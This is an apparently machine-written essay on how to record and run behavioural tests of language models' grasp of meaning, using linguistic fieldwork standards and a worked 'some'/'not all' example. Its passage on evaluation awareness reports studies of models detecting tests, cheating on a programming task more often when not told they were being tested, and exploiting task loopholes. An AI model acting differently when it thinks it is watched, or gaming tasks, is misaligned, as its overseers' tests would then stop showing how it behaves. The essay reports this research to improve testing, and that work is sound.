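# Replicable behavioural tests of language models: what to record, and what minimal pairs show about meaning

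## What counts as a complete piece of evidence about meaning

In a behavioural test of a language model, the tester gives the model a text and draws a conclusion from its responses, or from the probabilities it assigns to possible responses, without examining its internal workings. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots run on language models that have had further training. Many behavioural tests measure a skill, such as arithmetic or programming. Others provide evidence about meaning, such as whether a model uses "some" or "probably" as English speakers do, or whether its statements about itself mean what the same words would mean from a person.

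Tests of meaning share a problem with linguistics: nobody can observe a meaning. In *Varieties of semantic evidence*, Manfred Krifka compares the linguist with an astronomer. An astronomer can show that there is phosphorus on Sirius by pointing to bands in the star's light that also appear when phosphorus is burned in a laboratory. To show that an English sentence has a meaning, a linguist can at first point to little more than English speakers' agreement that it has one. Any further evidence has to come from what people do with the sentence, which is easy to misread. Krifka gives the example of Captain Cook, who pointed to the ground on an island in the New Hebrides to ask the island's name. The islanders took him to be asking about the ground and correctly answered *tanna*, which means "earth". Cook recorded the word as the island's name, and it is still used today.

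In 1933, Leonard Bloomfield defined the meaning of a form as the situation in which a speaker utters it together with the hearer's response. He concluded that an accurate science of meaning would require accurate knowledge of everything in the speaker's world. Krifka replies that linguists can study something much smaller, by taking one sentence, in one context, describing one situation, and asking whether speakers consider it true. Signe Rix Berthelin's *Semantic elicitation* (2020) describes the procedure. A researcher who suspects that an expression can carry a certain meaning designs a stimulus and a task so that the speaker's response can reasonably count as a sign that the expression does or does not carry it. The inference from response to meaning depends on this design, so readers need to know the design to judge the inference.

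### The four-part standard

Lisa Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork* (2022), turns this into a rule about reporting. Matthewson studies meaning in St'át'imcets and Gitksan, two Indigenous languages of British Columbia, by working with small numbers of speakers over many years. The rule comes from a 2016 manuscript that she wrote with Judith Tonhauser, *Empirical evidence in research on meaning*. On their account a full piece of data contains:

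1. a linguistic expression;
2. a context in which someone utters it;
3. a native speaker's response to a task that involves the expression in that context;
4. information about the speakers who responded.

Three English examples from the same paper show what the parts do. The first is "Jane ate all the cookies and saved two for later." In the second, Violet has exactly three children, a new colleague asks how many she has, and she replies "I have two." In the third, a one-minute-old baby stops crying and smiles for the first time, and his father says "He smiled again!" Matthewson uses these examples to argue against Alexandra Aikhenvald, a linguist who holds that fieldworkers should gather examples only from natural texts and conversation, never by asking speakers about constructed sentences. Matthewson expects most readers to notice at once that something is wrong in all three, and two acquaintances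 she tried them on had no trouble either. There is no obvious reason why speakers of other languages should be less able to judge their own.

The Jane sentence contradicts itself, because "all" leaves nothing to save. Whether the other two sentences are acceptable depends entirely on their contexts. "He smiled again!" is a good sentence about almost any baby, but it fails here because "again" presupposes an earlier smile and there was none. If a linguist reported only that speakers reject "He smiled again!", a second linguist could not confirm the result, because they would imagine a different baby, who may have smiled before.

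The task matters as much. Matthewson asks her readers whether the utterances sound fully acceptable, and tells them that she is not asking why. If she had asked whether Violet's reply is true, some readers might have said yes, because a woman with three children does have two, while still finding the reply strange. Matthewson holds that asking about truth differs from asking about acceptability, and she usually avoids asking her own consultants about truth because "truth" is a loaded word. Even a clear rejection can mislead. She reports that a Hausa speaker rejected a well-formed sentence meaning "Audu is cooking beans". Audu is a man's name, and when prompted, the speaker explained that men don't cook. If only a tick or a cross had been recorded, the sentence would have been classed as ill-formed.

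A complete record lets other people both reproduce and replicate a result. In a reproduction, they recompute the result from the original responses, which exposes errors in counting and analysis. In a replication, they follow the same procedure with speakers and collect new responses, which exposes results that depended on one session or one group of people. Shared data are enough for a reproduction, but a replication requires a record of the procedure. Matthewson asks for openness about methods to make replication possible, in the same language or another.

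### The dispute over how experimental the work must be

The four parts define what one piece of data contains, but not how many pieces a claim needs, and linguists disagree about that. In *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2013), Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko describe the prevalent method as an author judging the acceptability of a sentence, sometimes with comments from colleagues. They argue that this method cannot properly test a hypothesis. It typically uses one participant and one sentence. Researcher and participant may both be biased towards the answer they expect, and sentences the researcher has recently been thinking about may influence the judgement.

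To address these faults, Gibson and Fedorenko, whom Matthewson quotes, call for many participants and many different materials, so that a quirk of one sentence cannot produce the effect. Participants should not know the hypothesis, and should see distractor items that hide it. The experimenter should also counterbalance the lists, giving different participants different versions of the items in different random orders. Colin Phillips had defended the older practice by arguing that no mistaken intuition had ever become the basis of a widely accepted generalisation. Gibson and Fedorenko reply with three cases in which they say one did. Jon Sprouse, Diogo Almeida and others have argued against them that informal judgements are mostly reliable.

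Jacobson argues in *What is — or, for that matter, isn’t — ‘experimental' semantics?* that most work on meaning has always been experimental, and that the newer methods often amount to collecting intuitions on a large scale, though more subjects may well make for a better experiment. In 2020, Kathryn Davidson proposed a more usable version of this idea, in which "experimental" is a gradable predicate, like "tall", and a study can be more or less experimental along seven dimensions. Matthewson accepts the proposal and gives advice on each dimension for fieldworkers and anyone else who collects data about meaning.

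| Davidson's dimension | Matthewson's advice |
|---|---|
| Controlled changes to the linguistic form | Always |
| Controlled changes to the context | Always |
| Open procedures and data | Always, to a reasonable extent |
| Controlled choice of speakers or signers | As far as possible, and as far as the question warrants |
| Quantitative reporting | The same |
| Statistical analysis | The same |
| Controlled type of response | Not necessary, but be open about the task |

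Matthewson replies to Gibson and Fedorenko that a more experimental method is not always better. One reason is practical. St'át'imcets had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018 and Gitksan about 523, so nobody can draw a controlled sample of speakers of either language. Gibson and Fedorenko concede this for such languages but call the resulting conclusions weaker and more speculative. Matthewson disagrees, because she takes the object of study to be the grammatical system in a single speaker's head. She also thinks that some questions don't justify a large experiment. If the first three to five speakers accept a construction immediately and without qualification, a study with a hundred participants costs more and adds little. Tonhauser works on roughly that smaller scale, with about five pieces of data from three to five speakers for each hypothesis, and she typically reports a hypothesis only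 when all the speakers agree on all the pieces.

The rest of the reply concerns what large experiments lose. Researchers who ran experiments on Akan, a West African language, with methods that had worked for European languages got results that conflicted with their own small-scale fieldwork. The causes they discuss include variable spelling and participants who had never encountered such a procedure. Fixed response scales also lose information. In one Gitksan session, the speaker heard two versions of a warning about a bomb wired to a door, rejected the one with the "progressive future", and explained that it makes the explosion certain "whether you touch the door or not". A score of two out of seven would have recorded the rejection but not the reason, which was what the researchers wanted to learn.

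The practical half of this defence mostly doesn't apply to language models, because a tester can usually give a model hundreds of items at modest cost and has little excuse for resting a claim on one. The point about fixed scales still applies, since a model's bare "no" is as ambiguous as the Hausa speaker's.

### An example, and how a model answers it

Suppose a folder held twenty files. Dana checked all twenty and then said, "Some of the files were deleted." The tester gives this story to a model and asks, "Does it follow that not all of the files were deleted? Answer yes or no." In a second version, Dana checked only ten of the twenty, and every other word stays the same. The two versions form what linguists call a minimal pair. This pair changes the context and keeps the expression the same.

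"Some" is compatible with "all", since a speaker can say "some of the files were deleted, in fact all of them" without contradiction. Listeners nonetheless tend to hear "not all", because a speaker who knew that every file was gone would normally have said so. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, and it is also why Violet's "I have two" is so odd. The inference depends on what the speaker knows. After a full check, Dana's choice of "some" is good evidence that at least one file survived. After half a check it is much weaker evidence, because the sentence fits two cases. Dana may have found a surviving file among the ten and so know that not all were deleted, or may have found all ten gone and know nothing about the others. A reader who draws the inference as people do should therefore answer "yes" more readily in the first version than in the second, while a reader who takes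 "follow" in the strict logical sense should answer "no" to both.

What the model does with the question is a matter of arithmetic. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The model takes the whole sequence of tokens and computes a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

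p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one, until it draws a special token that marks the end. *T* is the temperature, which the tester can often set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and by convention a temperature of zero means always taking the top one.

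In an invented example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 in the full-check version at temperature 1. Over many runs, it will answer "yes" about 70 per cent of the time. With the same scores, that rises to about 84 per cent at temperature 0.5, and at temperature zero the model answers "yes" on every run. The model is the same in all three cases, so a report that "the model said yes" could describe any of them.

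A tester with access to the model's probabilities can read them directly instead of estimating them by sampling. The probability of a string of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If "not" has probability 0.5 and "all" has probability 0.2 after "not", then "not all" has probability 0.1. Because such products shrink fast, researchers usually work with log probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers, which they can add instead of multiplying. In this example, −0.69 plus −1.61 gives −2.30. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning that the software happened to sample first.

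### The four parts carried over to a model

Tonhauser and Matthewson wrote their standard for people who speak a language natively. Applying it to language models is an analogy, justified only by its usefulness, though published checklists for reporting studies of these models include some of the same requirements. Papers on language models already describe their human judges in much this way. In *LIEDER* (2024), a test of how models recognise the entities that a text introduces, 80 native English speakers recruited online saw the same target items as the models. They read each context and its continuation at 300 milliseconds a word and moved a slider to give a judgement; each did 2 practice trials, 16 target trials and 8 controls. For one of the human checks in *Meaning Contracts* (2026), three native speakers made 60 forced choices each, without seeing the hypothesis or any model output.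 A reader can tell from such descriptions who answered and what they had to do. By analogy, researchers should report the same information about the model.

In a test of a language model, the expression becomes the prompt, in the narrow sense of the wording being tested, which here is Dana's sentence. The context is everything else the response depends on, including the story about the folder and any standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, worked examples and tools. The response task is the yes-or-no question and the rule for scoring the output. Information about the speakers becomes information about the respondent, which means the model version, settings, software and date that identify the exact system that answered. A complete record gives all four in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

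Testing a model differs from fieldwork with a person in several ways. A person in a fieldwork session interprets a sentence in a given situation, drawing on a lifetime of experience that can't be fully recorded. A model receives the sentence, situation and question as one sequence of tokens, and the tester decides which parts to call the prompt and which to call the context. The model's context is therefore easier to record in full than a person's, at least when the tester controls all the text that reaches the model.

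The comparison with human speakers has further limits. Gibson and Fedorenko's call for many test materials applies easily to models, but their call for many participants does not. A thousand samples from one model are like one speaker answering a thousand times, with no memory of earlier answers if each run starts afresh, and they don't show how another model would respond. It is also harder to ensure that a model is naive, since its training text may include a published test item along with its answer and the theory behind it.

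The largest difference between a native speaker and a model is what their responses are evidence of. On Matthewson's view, a language consists of what its native speakers have in their heads, so a speaker's judgement is evidence about what an English sentence means. We don't have to treat a model's response as the same kind of evidence. If a model answers "yes" to both versions of the files question, the tester has learned something about how this model handles "some", and the word's meaning in English is unchanged.

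## The prompt and the context: what the model was actually given

In the files test, the prompt is Dana's sentence. Software adds several pieces of text besides the story and the question. The tester may never have seen some of them, and any of them can change the probability of "yes".

### The full input, from top to bottom

The first text in the sequence often comes from the provider, the company that runs the model. In a consumer chat app, these instructions can run to many pages on tone, safety and formatting. Not all companies publish them, and a company can change them overnight. The system message comes next. It contains the standing instructions from whoever built the application, which in a test is usually the tester. Even a harmless-looking message such as "You are a careful logician" matters, because it encourages the strict reading of "follow". If the tester left the system message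 empty, they should record that.

A chat template then joins the separate messages into one string, with markers showing where the system message ends, the user's turn begins and the model's reply should start. Some published templates also add a default system message or today's date if the tester supplies neither, so the same script can send different text on different days. Each chat model is trained with one particular template. If the tester leaves it out or uses another model's, the input no longer resembles what the model was trained on.

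Many tests include worked examples, which researchers call in-context or few-shot examples. The context includes their number, order and labels, and even the punctuation between them. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the separator between examples alone shifted accuracy by 30 percentage points. Earlier turns of the conversation are also part of the context, including the model's own replies. If the tester asks about Dana's full check and then, in the same conversation, about the half check, the second answer depends partly on the first.

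If the model can use tools, such as web search or a file reader, the input also contains a description of each tool, usually near the top, and later whatever the tools return. A model with a file reader might try to open Dana's folder instead of answering. The scenario, the target sentence and the question come after all this.

The best record is the final string the model received, including every space and line break. Testers who run a model on their own machine can print that string, but those who use a commercial interface can save only the request and the reply.

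| Part of the text | Model on the tester's own machine | Commercial developer interface | Consumer chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | None | Possible, usually hidden | Present, sometimes public |
| System message | Visible | Visible | Provider's text plus the user's preferences |
| Chat template | Visible | Usually hidden | Hidden |
| Examples, earlier turns, scenario | Visible | Visible | Visible, apart from any memories of other chats |
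| Tool descriptions | Visible | Visible for the tester's own tools | Mostly hidden |
| Model's reasoning before its answer | Visible | Often only a summary | Often only a summary |

The last row concerns the model's own reasoning, and the answer depends on this text as much as on anything the tester wrote. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of which parts of a model's surroundings influence its behaviour, the researchers had to restrict one analysis to a subset of models because they had only summaries of the reasoning, or nothing, for many of the others.

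Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to archive exact prompts, raw outputs, metadata and code, and to document any deviation from the plan. A description such as "we asked the model whether the inference follows" can't replace the exact prompt, because small differences in wording can have large effects. Where parts of the context are hidden from the tester, the honest entry is "unknown", with the name of the interface. Lin also warns that providers may update models silently, which can make a study impossible to repeat even when the tester has saved everything.

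### How much wording and formatting matter

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions across more than 6.5 million test instances, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that this changed both the scores and which model did best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which summarises both studies, adds a case from the same period in which scores from the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat differed by 45 points.

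More recent work suggests that part of the effect came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the questions of six benchmarks, each in 12 templates that differed in instruction wording and answer format. They scored the results both with the older method of fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer letters or searching the reply for an exact string, and with a newer method in which a second language model judges whether the reply matches the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 under fixed rules and 0.005 under the newer method. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the fixed rules could recognise equivalent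 expressions, the two methods gave similar results. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than earlier work implied.

That conclusion holds for averages over many questions, but the same paper's results for single questions are less reassuring. Human annotators judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73 per cent of the questions, so for about a quarter, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On the hardest science benchmark, the verdict was constant for only 52 per cent. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Gains and losses cancel in an average over hundreds of questions, but they may not in a test of meaning, which often uses only a handful of items.

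The models in that study were small or have since been replaced. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones by showing them transcripts of conversations and asking, in 20 different wordings, whether each came from a test or from real use. On two benchmarks of practical work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction (a score between 0.00 and 0.05). When asked about the interaction's origin, it scored above 0.89 on the same transcripts. A wording that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another.

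GPT-5.4's answers are not necessarily inconsistent. A benchmark can consist of real professional tasks, in which case "to accomplish a practical task" is a defensible answer about motivation even though the transcript comes from a test. Two questions that a tester regards as interchangeable may differ in meaning, and a careful respondent will then answer them differently.

### One wording is a sample of one

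Gibson and Fedorenko's case for using many sentences applies equally to the text around the sentence. Suppose a tester asks the files question in *k* wordings and runs each one *n* times. If the true rate of "yes" varies from wording to wording with variance σ_w², and single answers vary around the rate for their wording with variance σ_r², the variance of the overall average is

σ_w² / k + σ_r² / (kn)

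Adding runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average "yes" rate is 70 per cent, with a standard deviation between wordings of 10 points. A thousand runs of a single wording give a standard error of about 10 points, and so do ten thousand. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across twenty wordings reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points. The formula assumes that the tester drew the wordings at random from all the acceptable ones. Nobody has such a list, and twenty paraphrases that one program derived from one original will resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

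A tester of meaning must also decide what may vary. In the files test the word "some" has to stay, because "several of the files" would be a different expression and might give a different result. The story, instructions and layout can change. The question can too, but it needs care, because similar wordings can differ in meaning. "Does it follow that not all of the files were deleted?" is closer to a question about logic, while "Would you conclude that not all of the files were deleted?" is closer to one about what a listener would ordinarily think. Lin's examples show the same difficulty. In one study, models' moral judgements changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)", which is plainly a formatting change. In another, GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief story fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Lin takes this as a sign that the model relied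 on superficial cues. That may be right, but the comparison does not measure sensitivity to wording, because "on" describes a different situation, in which a character can see the object.

A reasonable procedure is to fix the set of wordings before seeing any results, to include several kinds of change, and to ask people who don't know the hypothesis whether the versions mean the same. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts changes into types such as vocabulary, syntax and word form, and its experiments cover 120 tasks and five chat models. A tester who needs to try out wordings first can follow Lin's advice for classification tasks, which is to refine the prompt on one set of items and run the final version on another, so that the published wording isn't simply the one that happened to work best on the items tested.

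*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes that testers keep every paraphrase that passes a check of its meaning, report the worst and best accuracy alongside the usual figure, and make each result traceable to the change that produced it. A test of meaning may have no accuracy to report, but the tester can still give the rate of "yes" for every wording. If nineteen wordings show a difference between Dana's full check and her half check and one does not, the report should include that one too.

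### How added examples changed apparent competence

In one experiment, context determined whether a model seemed to have an ability at all. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, tested whether models apply a known concept's properties to a new concept. The text states that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla. The tester then compares the log probability of "has a flat tail" after "a wug" with its log probability after "a dax". The first should be higher because beavers have flat tails. Earlier tests had found models at chance, 50 per cent, on these items.

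Misra and colleagues gave 12 models between zero and six worked examples, with and without instructions. If the correct animal always comes first in the examples, a model can succeed by favouring whichever animal comes first, without using anything about the animals themselves. The researchers therefore made one set of examples in which the first animal was always correct and another in which the second was, and tested the models with each set on items of both arrangements. A model that relies on position does well on one arrangement and badly on the other. The animals, properties and invented words in the examples never appeared in the test items.

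With no examples, the models stayed at chance on average, even with instructions. With more examples they improved steadily and reached about the level of their plain knowledge of beavers and gorillas, mostly without relying on position. The researchers then kept the facts but changed the form, asking "Which one of them has a flat tail?" and comparing the probabilities of "wug" and "dax" as answers. Many models now relied on position. Among the eight models without instruction training, this happened in about 11 of 16 cases, and in nine of those it drastically lowered performance. The four instruction-trained models stayed above chance in both forms, although one of them favoured the first creature even when every example pointed to the second.

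So whether these models have the ability depends on the context. They lack it when given no examples, have it when given six, and in many cases lose it again when the tester asks a question. The figures with instructions are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried four instruction texts and reported the best one for each model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the result doesn't show what today's systems can do with wugs.

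Such examples may reveal an ability the model already has, or they may teach it a new one. Terra Blevins investigated this in 2023 with a different task, described in The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on after seeing a few examples. When Blevins swapped the labels consistently, so that every noun carried some other category's label, performance collapsed, and the model often gave the original label despite the examples. Using meaningless numbers as labels reduced performance much less. The model was evidently drawing on something it had learned before the test, and a search of its public training text found many instances of the same labelling task. Testers who report good results from only a few examples should therefore say whether the training text contained the task, if they can check.

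### Signs of a test as part of the context

A prompt that describes an invented folder with exactly twenty files and then asks for a one-word answer looks more like a benchmark than a message from an office worker. Models learn from text that includes many tests, and their responses can depend on such signs as on anything else in the input. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", without implying anything about consciousness.

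When asked directly, current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models would detect tests without being asked.

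How often models mention testing unprompted varies so much between tests that a tester can't rely on a rate from someone else's study. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's research blog how often the model o3 mentioned alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, when responding to them. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of responses during one stage of training, but remained zero on tests of engineering skill. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which looks at models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that visible mentions were extremely rare. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which six models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one safety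 test, and in 5 to 24 per cent of comparable cases from real programming work.

A model's failure to mention testing isn't good evidence that it hasn't detected a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal states of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to a set of test prompts did not mention testing, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did.

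The most direct way to find out whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour is to add a sentence telling the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a line at the start of each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation. The line greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models it was tried on. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed a similar line before a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Both experiments measure the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ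 from the effect of the model noticing the signs by itself.

Other results point to weaker or less predictable effects. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models. Only 21 of 140 changes of framing significantly affected compliance with harmful requests, though the largest raised it by 30 points. How well a model detected tests was a poor predictor of how its behaviour would change. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings *less* often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 points, which is the opposite of the usual fear. They explain the difference by the purpose a model attributes to the test. Attempts whose reasoning correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when the reasoning identified it as a test of resistance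 to malicious instructions. The attempts were grouped by the model's own guess, not assigned at random, so the figures don't prove that the guess caused the failure. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

In tests of meaning, what the model guesses the test is for may matter more than whether it recognises a test. A model that treats the files question as a logic exercise has a good reason to answer "no" to both versions, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it doesn't draw the ordinary inference from "some". Where the reasoning is visible, the tester can count the responses that describe the question as a puzzle or a test, and report whether the count comes from full reasoning or from summaries. A keyword search may undercount, since some models refer to graders in unusual words.

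The record should also quote any text that announces or suggests a test, and the tester can rerun the items with such a line added or removed. More natural material also helps keep the model from suspecting a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulations of ordinary use brought three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 to within 2.6 times their level in real traffic, much closer than handcrafted tests did. Li and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score next to every benchmark result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that a score alone doesn't show how awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made, but gave little or no estimate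 of how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

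## The response task: how the answer is elicited and scored

After settling the wording of Dana's story, a tester still has to decide how the model should respond to it. In the files test, the model answers yes or no. Other tasks could test the same inference from "some" to "not all", and each would require the model to do something besides make that inference.

| Task | In the files test | What it needs besides the inference |
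|---|---|---|
| Comparing string probabilities | Compare the log probabilities of "Not all of the files were deleted" and "All of the files were deleted" after the story | Access to the probabilities, and sentences whose likelihood depends on the inference |
| Forced choice | "Which conclusion fits better, A or B?" | Comparing two texts and linking the choice to a letter |
| Yes/no judgement | "Does it follow that not all of the files were deleted?" | A threshold for how strong an inference must be to earn a "yes" |
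| Rating | "How likely is it, from 1 to 7, that a file survived?" | Consistent use of a numerical scale |
| Free text | "What do we now know about the folder?" | Mentioning the inference unprompted, and a grader who recognises it |
| Action in a simulated setting | Give the model file tools and ask it to restore the folder | Planning, using tools, and a goal for which the inference matters |

Comparing string probabilities is the least demanding task for a language model, because the model already assigns probabilities to text, but it can't answer every question about meaning. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) deals with sentences in which "he" could refer to either of two men. Because the word is the same on both readings, it has only one probability, so the researchers had to ask the model which man it referred to.

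Asking a model for a judgement requires that it can answer questions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) leaves prompted judgements out of its main comparison partly because small models without instruction training may be unable to do so. Actions are even harder to interpret. A model that restores all twenty files without looking may have missed the inference or chosen the quickest method. A model that looks first may do so with every folder, whether or not it made the inference.

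### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

A metalinguistic judgement is an answer to a question about language, such as whether a sentence is good English. By 2023 some researchers were drawing large conclusions from such judgements. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, for instance, had asked GPT-3 to judge sentences and concluded that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that such a prompt tests both whether the model has a linguistic generalisation and whether it can report the result of applying it.

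To test a model on the words "The keys to the cabinet", a tester can read off the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, which Hu and Levy call direct measurement. The tester can instead quote the words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that performed this second task perfectly would give each word the same probability with both methods.

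Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks. In word prediction, the model had to supply the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items that appeared after the models' training. In word comparison, it had to pick the more plausible ending in 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two tasks used 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the model had to answer yes or no about each sentence separately, and in the other it saw both sentences and had to pick the better one.

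Each task had a direct version and three prompted versions: a plain question, an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant", and a more elaborate question that put the sentence further from the answer. The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

The methods disagreed, and direct measurement nearly always did as well as prompting or better. But the smallest Flan-T5 did best at word prediction when given the instruction, and in a preliminary Mandarin experiment, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.8 on sentence comparison when prompted and only 0.6 by direct measurement. The two methods' results correlated less the further the task was from word prediction and the further the prompt was from the bare sentence. Showing both sentences together improved the prompted answers of every model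 that scored above chance. In the yes/no task, part of the gap may come from the scoring, because direct measurement only has to rank the two sentences, while the prompted model has to say "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

Hu and Levy concluded that a failure under prompting can't establish that a model lacks a linguistic generalisation. Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because more time or resources would not help it recover from a mistake as they would help a person. Hu and Levy replied that the model's probabilities may contain information that it fails to use when asked a question.

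### What changed with later models

The six models are long out of date, and larger ones do not show the same advantage for direct measurement. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for models at or above that size. Yet the two methods often gave different results on the same pair, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

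Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's prompted answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no evidence of this, and concluded that the knowledge behind prompted answers is real but differs from the knowledge that produces the probabilities.

Each method may have its own weak spots. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found one for direct measurement of string probabilities, using a test of emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", the sentence "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type, and tested 17 instruction-trained models. String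 probabilities beat chance for every model, but forced choice did significantly better in several of the larger ones, reaching 95.3 per cent with the largest Gemma 4 model. Yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold tags unasked, so both sentences are improbable as output and comparing their probabilities gives noisy results. A forced choice puts the unusual typography in the input, where its improbability matters less. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#swam#:$". Accuracy fell overall, but it fell more for string probabilities, and the number of cases in which forced choice was significantly more accurate rose from five to twelve. Pasternak compares string probabilities to production and prompting to comprehension. On that view, testers should use both methods when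 they can.

Chat training improves some prompted answers more than others. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The chat versions did better on questions about grammar, but hardly better on questions about concepts, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because the models had to give the likely next word in "What can absorb shocks?", which is already a complete question.

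All four studies measured the probability of an answer given immediately after the question. They did not test how the methods compare when a model first writes out a chain of thought, which Hu and Levy thought might correct some errors. A tester can force a reasoning model to answer immediately, but then the test no longer measures the model as people use it.

Testers often cannot choose their method, because most commercial models now give no access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens. OpenAI removed this access from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. Without it, the tester has to ask the question many times and count the answers, which hides small differences in probability. If the probability of "yes" is 0.999 in one version of a test and 0.99 in the other, the odds differ tenfold, but a hundred runs of each will probably produce no more than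 one or two "no" answers in total.

### From probabilities to a verdict

With access to the probabilities, the tester still has to turn them into a score. The simplest is the summed log probability of a string *s* made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

log P(s) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Longer strings tend to score lower, so many researchers divide by the number of tokens to get the mean log probability:

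log P(s) / n

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, a test of Chinese grammar, chose the mean because some of their sentence pairs differ in length.

The choice between summed and mean log probability can reverse the result. Suppose that after Dana's sentence, a model gives "Not all of the files were deleted" a summed log probability of −9.1 over seven tokens, and "All of the files were deleted" −8.4 over six. The "all" sentence has the higher sum, so the model seems to have missed the inference. But the means are −1.30 and −1.40, so the "not all" sentence has the higher mean. If the tester instead compares the scores of one fixed sentence after Dana's full check and after her half check, the sentence's length stays the same, so the sum and the mean give the same ranking.

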